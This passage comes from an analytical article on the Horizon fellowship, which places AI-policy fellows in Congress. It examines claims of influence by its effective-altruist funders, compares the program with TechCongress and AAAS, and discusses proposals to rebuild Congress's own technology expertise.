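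Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, had a Horizon fellow in his office. While the fellow was there, his office worked with that of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, in August 2025, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defense act. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

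The sequence of events hints at influence, and the office's silence does nothing to dispel that suspicion, but Banks had other reasons to act. The Examiner itself notes that national security hawks also want export controls, and Warren's part in the letters suggests that the concern was not limited to one office or party. Showing influence would require evidence of what the fellow wrote and of whether Banks would have proposed something similar without it, and nobody has published evidence on either point.

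Even if the fellow did draft the bill, it is unclear how much the funder would have profited. Giving American buyers priority would plausibly help American AI companies, including Anthropic. But the Examiner cites Altman's view that these companies were not short of high-end chips at the time. If so, priority would be worth little. Congress left the measure out of the final defense act in December 2025.

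Horizon told the newspaper that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions". An unnamed source close to the institute said that fellows' views on export controls and effective altruism vary widely. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. This variety is evidence against a disciplined bloc, though a program could still tilt policy if most of its fellows leaned one way.

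### The attack from the right

By late 2025, critics such as David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had become louder than the researchers who wanted stricter rules on present harms. Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt attributed more than $1 billion in spending to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest.

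Sacks called the entire billion dollars "propaganda money", which is misleading because it covers efforts to study or reduce the risk as well as efforts to publicize it. His other evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes, since the two countries are so different. To attribute it to the money, Sacks would need to show that American opinion changed where or when the money arrived.

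Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. This was a good reply in 2025 but is weaker now. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were also publicly warning about AI, so the poll does not measure how much donors had contributed to this concern.

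In September 2026 the criticism became a government campaign. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini attributes this effort to fears that regulation would help China and that slower development would hurt the stock market. The administration also had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which it had barred from federal agencies and which had sued in response. The administration was therefore hardly a neutral judge of who was influencing AI policy, though that does not make its claims false.

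Most of this criticism is about money and public opinion. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported accusations of a coordinated "doomerism" campaign. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) looked at advocacy groups and campaign donations, which are different channels of influence from paid staff.

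Bull Moose Project says that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Fellows have worked in such places, as Politico had reported three years earlier, but a placement alone does not show whether a fellow was "EA-aligned".

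The group also presents the whole network as a Democratic operation, and says that 99.8 percent of the donors' political giving went to Democrats. But Horizon has placed fellows with both parties. The Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and its main example was a Republican senator's bill.

### Two opposite accusations

Critics on the left generally think the network serves AI companies. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Sacks and the Pentagon think the network cripples American AI. Both views can be true if a rule slows the whole industry but hurts one company's rivals more than the company itself. Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture", meaning that it used talk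 of safety to obtain rules in its own favor.

Almost any rule on frontier AI can then count as evidence for either side, because a rule that costs the companies money can be read as hobbling them, and one they can afford can be read as protecting them. The informative cases are those where a company's commercial interest conflicts with the funder's safety aims. Export controls are a poor test, since priority for American chip buyers could please both Anthropic and people who worry about Chinese AI. Licensing is a better test, and on that issue the funder's grantees disagreed with Anthropic but agreed with OpenAI.

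To show that fellows hamper the industry, critics would need to identify a rule that has burdened AI companies and a record linking its text to a fellow. To show that fellows serve the industry, they would need a similar record for a provision that helped a company at the expense of safety or competition. Drafts, emails or a supervisor's account could provide that record. Blumenthal's office was asked about licensing and Banks's about chips, and neither would say what its fellow had done.

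## The defence from common fellowship practice and the fellows' independence

Horizon and its backers answer their critics with two arguments. The first is that outside funders pay for fellows all over Washington, so Horizon is not unusual. The second is that Horizon's fellows reach their own conclusions, whoever pays them. Neither argument establishes the other, because how common an arrangement is doesn't determine whether it compromises the fellows' independence.

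### How Horizon compares with other programs

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also pay for fellows in Congress.

AAAS, a scientific society, has placed scientists in government since the early 1970s. Its program now supports over 250 fellows a year across all three branches, with a budget of more than $16 million, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*.

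TechCongress is younger and much smaller. As an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, its founder, Travis Moore, had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he went to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable", Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Moore started TechCongress in late 2015. It has sent 130 fellows to Congress since 2016, according to its *About Us* page, and TechCongress (2026) announced a class of 16 in January 2026. Its donors include the Knight and Ford foundations, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists grants of $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026.

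Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article was mainly about a new AAAS program, a "rapid response" cohort of AI fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI, proposed the cohort to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. Mundie argued that the next regular class would arrive too late for the debate on AI legislation. By October six fellows were working in the Senate, and two of them had previously worked at big technology firms. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. Horizon gave $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". Senators Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the new fellows. The program still exists under the name Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *Career Development*.

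| | AAAS fellowships | AAAS rapid response AI cohort | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | Early 1970s | 2023 | Late 2015 | 2022 |
| Size | Over 250 fellows a year | 6 in 2023 | 16 in 2026 | 35 in training or placement in 2026 |
| Funders | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | Five AI companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Foundations | Open Philanthropy's affiliates, donor-advised funds and smaller donors |
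| Subjects | Science and technology in general | AI | Technology policy, from AI to climate | Mainly AI and biotechnology |
| Who chooses the placement | Fellows find one with AAAS's help | Companies have no say, according to AAAS | Fellow and office, after introductions | Fellow and host, after introductions |
| Main safeguards | Little corporate money | Companies do not pick fellows | No corporate money; no funder above 25% of the budget; conflict-of-interest statement | No corporate money; no donors who seek specific policy outcomes |

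The programs are much alike for fellows. Open Philanthropy's organizers wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they expected their fellowship to "closely resemble" TechCongress and AAAS in its training, help with matching and target government offices. People also move between the programs. One member of the 2022 cohort had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation, according to his Open Philanthropy biography. In January 2026, Horizon and TechCongress fellows toured Capitol Hill together.

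Horizon's fellows are not the only ones who work on export controls, although the Washington Examiner emphasised their work on the subject. A former TechCongress fellow now handles export controls, among other things, for Senator Cynthia Lummis, and offices that work on export controls came to TechCongress's launch event.

However, Horizon has given money to both TechCongress and the AAAS cohort, so these two precedents that its defenders cite are not wholly separate from it.

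Horizon least resembles other fellowship programs in its funding and subject matter. TechCongress says that no funder provides more than a quarter of its budget, while Good Ventures supplied nearly all of Horizon's contributions in 2022. New nonprofits often depend on one donor, and TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and later gave up corporate funding. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon likewise had to raise money from a wide range of sources. But most of Horizon's 2024 money came through donor-advised funds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would now meet TechCongress's limit.

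TechCongress is also wary of specialists. Moore told Bordelon that it was "a red flag" when applicants said they wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of AI or biotechnology, which is reasonable, because an office writing an AI bill needs someone who understands AI. But Horizon's focus matters here because of who funds it. A foundation with strong views on AI that gives to TechCongress may end up supporting a fellow who works on the electricity grid, whereas nearly all of Horizon's fellows work on the two technologies that Open Philanthropy most fears could cause a catastrophe.

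TechCongress has stricter rules for individuals too. Fellows must sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest, including through the financial interests of their partners and dependents, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Staff also review the first round of applications without names. Fellows still have ties to industry, since about a third return to it afterwards.

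### Precedent and conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, who objected to Horizon's fellows in October 2023, was just as critical of the AAAS cohort in December. He told Bordelon that it was "never great when corporations are funding, essentially, congressional staffers". He said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff who worked on the Banking Committee. Because he objects to both programs, the similarity between them gives him no reason to drop his objection to Horizon.

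The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation also had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, which has hosted Horizon fellows, thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

Precedent shows that Horizon did not invent a peculiar route into Congress, and it makes Horizon harder to single out. Anyone who wants to remove its fellows but keep the AAAS cohort would have to explain why Dustin Moskovitz's money is worse than Nvidia's. On financial interest alone, the AAAS cohort has the more obvious conflict, because the companies that paid for it sell products that Congress may regulate. Moskovitz had a stake in only one such company and promised to give away the proceeds.

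AAAS told Bordelon that the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where fellows worked. This is a real safeguard, and Horizon describes a similar separation from its donors. But the people who run a program know that its funders can still decide whether to pay for next year's fellows.

The source of the money also does not determine what fellows work on. The AAAS cohort's subjects included AI ethics, information integrity, intellectual property and algorithmic risk, according to the news service Knowledgespeak. These are close to the present harms that Deborah Raji wanted Congress to address. Both the AI industry and Horizon helped pay for the work.

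### What protects a fellow's independence

Horizon's procedures give donors few ways to direct a fellow's work. Zwetsloot says Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows will work on. The host supervises the work once the placement begins. The House Science Committee told Politico that its fellow worked under the direction of its policy staff to advance the committee's priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness.

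Supervision protects well against a fellow who openly pursues a separate agenda. It protects less well against a slanted briefing, because an office usually takes a fellow when nobody there knows the subject well. A legislative director can see at once that a memo does not suit the senator's politics, but may not notice that it leaves out the best opposing argument.

Horizon also has a written policy on donors. It refuses money from anyone who appears to want the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes", Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. This would exclude a chipmaker that offered to pay for fellows who would oppose export controls, but not a donor who wanted more people in government to take catastrophic risks seriously and trusted that better policy would follow. Open Philanthropy seems to have had this more general kind of interest in the program.

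Horizon's fellows have gone to offices of both parties, and the Washington Examiner, which was hostile to the program, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also recruited from it. Heritage is not an effective-altruist organization, so its choice is decent evidence that hosts with quite different politics find the fellows useful. It is weaker evidence of what the fellows believe about AI. Both parties have members who worry about catastrophic risk and members who do not, so fellows placed evenly across the parties could still agree with one another on this question.

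Fellows' published essays against apocalyptic arguments would be better evidence, because they bear on the disputed belief itself. But the Examiner attributed the claim that such essays exist to an unnamed person close to Horizon who knew the fellows socially, and it named no essay or author. Even a few such essays would show only that dissenters can become fellows, not how common dissent is.

Horizon's leadership has closer ties to Open Philanthropy's circle than its fellows' placements suggest. Its co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, who founded that center and later ran RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Such ties are common in a small field and do not amount to control, but they make it likely that the people choosing fellows share some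 ideas about what makes an applicant promising.

### Who applies and who gets in

In October 2023 Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied that they screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. The denial is hard to reconcile with the program's early application form, which asked for a statement of motivation explaining how applicants' interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's aims for technology's effects on society. The organizers also said on the forum that, unlike TechCongress and AAAS, they preferred people who shared the funder's long-term focus.

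An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 was milder. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", and that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to share "any particular worldview or affiliation". These statements are compatible, since a libertarian and a socialist can both fear an engineered pandemic. But an applicant who thought these risks were overblown would have found the document mildly discouraging.

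By October 2023 Horizon had removed the wording about catastrophic risks from its fellowship page, and in its call for 2027 it asks for expertise in a technology instead. Zwetsloot ran the program both when Horizon stated this preference and after it stopped, so critics may reasonably wonder whether the preference disappeared or only the wording did. The old documents and the new call don't show which.

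Even neutral selectors could end up with a cohort that leans one way, because they can choose only from those who apply. An effective altruism opportunities board advertised the program under the heading "Global catastrophic risks" in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and under AI safety, information security and biosecurity in another listing. People who read such boards are more likely than other technologists to worry about catastrophe.

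In a hypothetical case, 10 percent of qualified technologists in general put catastrophic risk first, but 80 percent of the readers of these boards do. If half the applicants come from each group, 45 percent of the pool will put catastrophic risk first. Selectors who choose at random from that pool will get, on average, a cohort with the same share, more than four times the share among technologists in general.

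The effect doesn't require anyone to give instructions at any point, and the matching stage can add to it because fellows who care about advanced AI will tend to approach offices already working on the subject.

The size of the effect at Horizon depends on where its applicants come from. Horizon also recruits through ordinary channels, such as Binghamton University's careers site. A survey of fellows' views when they entered the program, with TechCongress fellows as a comparison group, would measure the lean far better than counts of Republican and Democratic offices.

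Some other programs make their outlook explicit. R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers congressional staff six weeks of sessions on AI "through a market-oriented lens". It trains existing staff rather than supplying new ones, so it has less direct access than Horizon, but participants know which viewpoint they are getting. Horizon says it takes no positions, so if its cohorts do lean one way, supervisors will have to discover that for themselves.

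### Experts whom Congress employs

Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He hoped programs like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. TechCongress has the same ultimate aim, according to the Hewlett Foundation, one of its funders. Many critics of outside influence also want permanent experts in government. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) made the case on behalf of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog group, and noted that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

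Congress once had such a staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to give lawmakers technical advice. According to Transformer, the office produced some 750 reports over 23 years, which committee leaders requested and a politically balanced board of about a dozen legislators approved. Republicans under House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money.

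Companies have helped fill the gap. In May 2026 a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other firms, as Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after the group returned, two representatives released their draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill is too long to have been written in four days, so the trip cannot account for most of it. But these aides will advise members on the bill from here, and without Horizon or TechCongress they would have fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

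Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the center-right American Enterprise Institute, thinks fellowships are broadly positive but do not solve the problem. He told Bordelon that most fellows leave within a year or two, so an office has to start again with someone new. He also points out that Congress sets its own budget and spends only a tiny share of the federal total on itself. He asked Transformer why Congress should rely on the private sector for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

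AI companies pay far more than Congress can, which explains why Congress cannot get certain people, but a shortage of jobs seems to be an equally serious obstacle. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third were able to. These fellows had already accepted modest pay to work there. Kosar's own explanation is that voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff, so few members will argue for more.

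Congress has rebuilt part of what it lost. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing".

In late October 2026 Representatives Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill with three other members to revive the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Similar bills have failed before, and this one was introduced with about two months left in the session. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, whereas Graves thinks a true equivalent of the old office would now cost close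 to $100 million.

The staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year at a time. An office that relied on them would have the high turnover that Kosar complains about, and an engineer on leave from Nvidia would raise the same question as a fellow partly funded by Nvidia. Permanent posts would avoid that turnover, but experts on committees can still lose their jobs when control of the House changes, because the majority party hires most committee staff.

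That same month, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for an AI policy fellow to join his staff in the next Congress and work only on AI. He told Irwin that the fellow would be "an additional person, on top of the legislative staffer" who already handles the subject. Moran does not sit on the main committees for AI legislation, so he has less access than some colleagues to the experts those committees employ.

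It is less clear who will pay the fellow. Moran's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the job a "paid position", which could mean a House salary or an outside stipend. Irwin describes the fellow as personal staff, which suggests that the money will come from Moran's office budget. If so, this is the kind of hiring Kosar recommends. But "fellow" is the usual title on Capitol Hill for someone paid from outside, and Irwin does not identify the payer.
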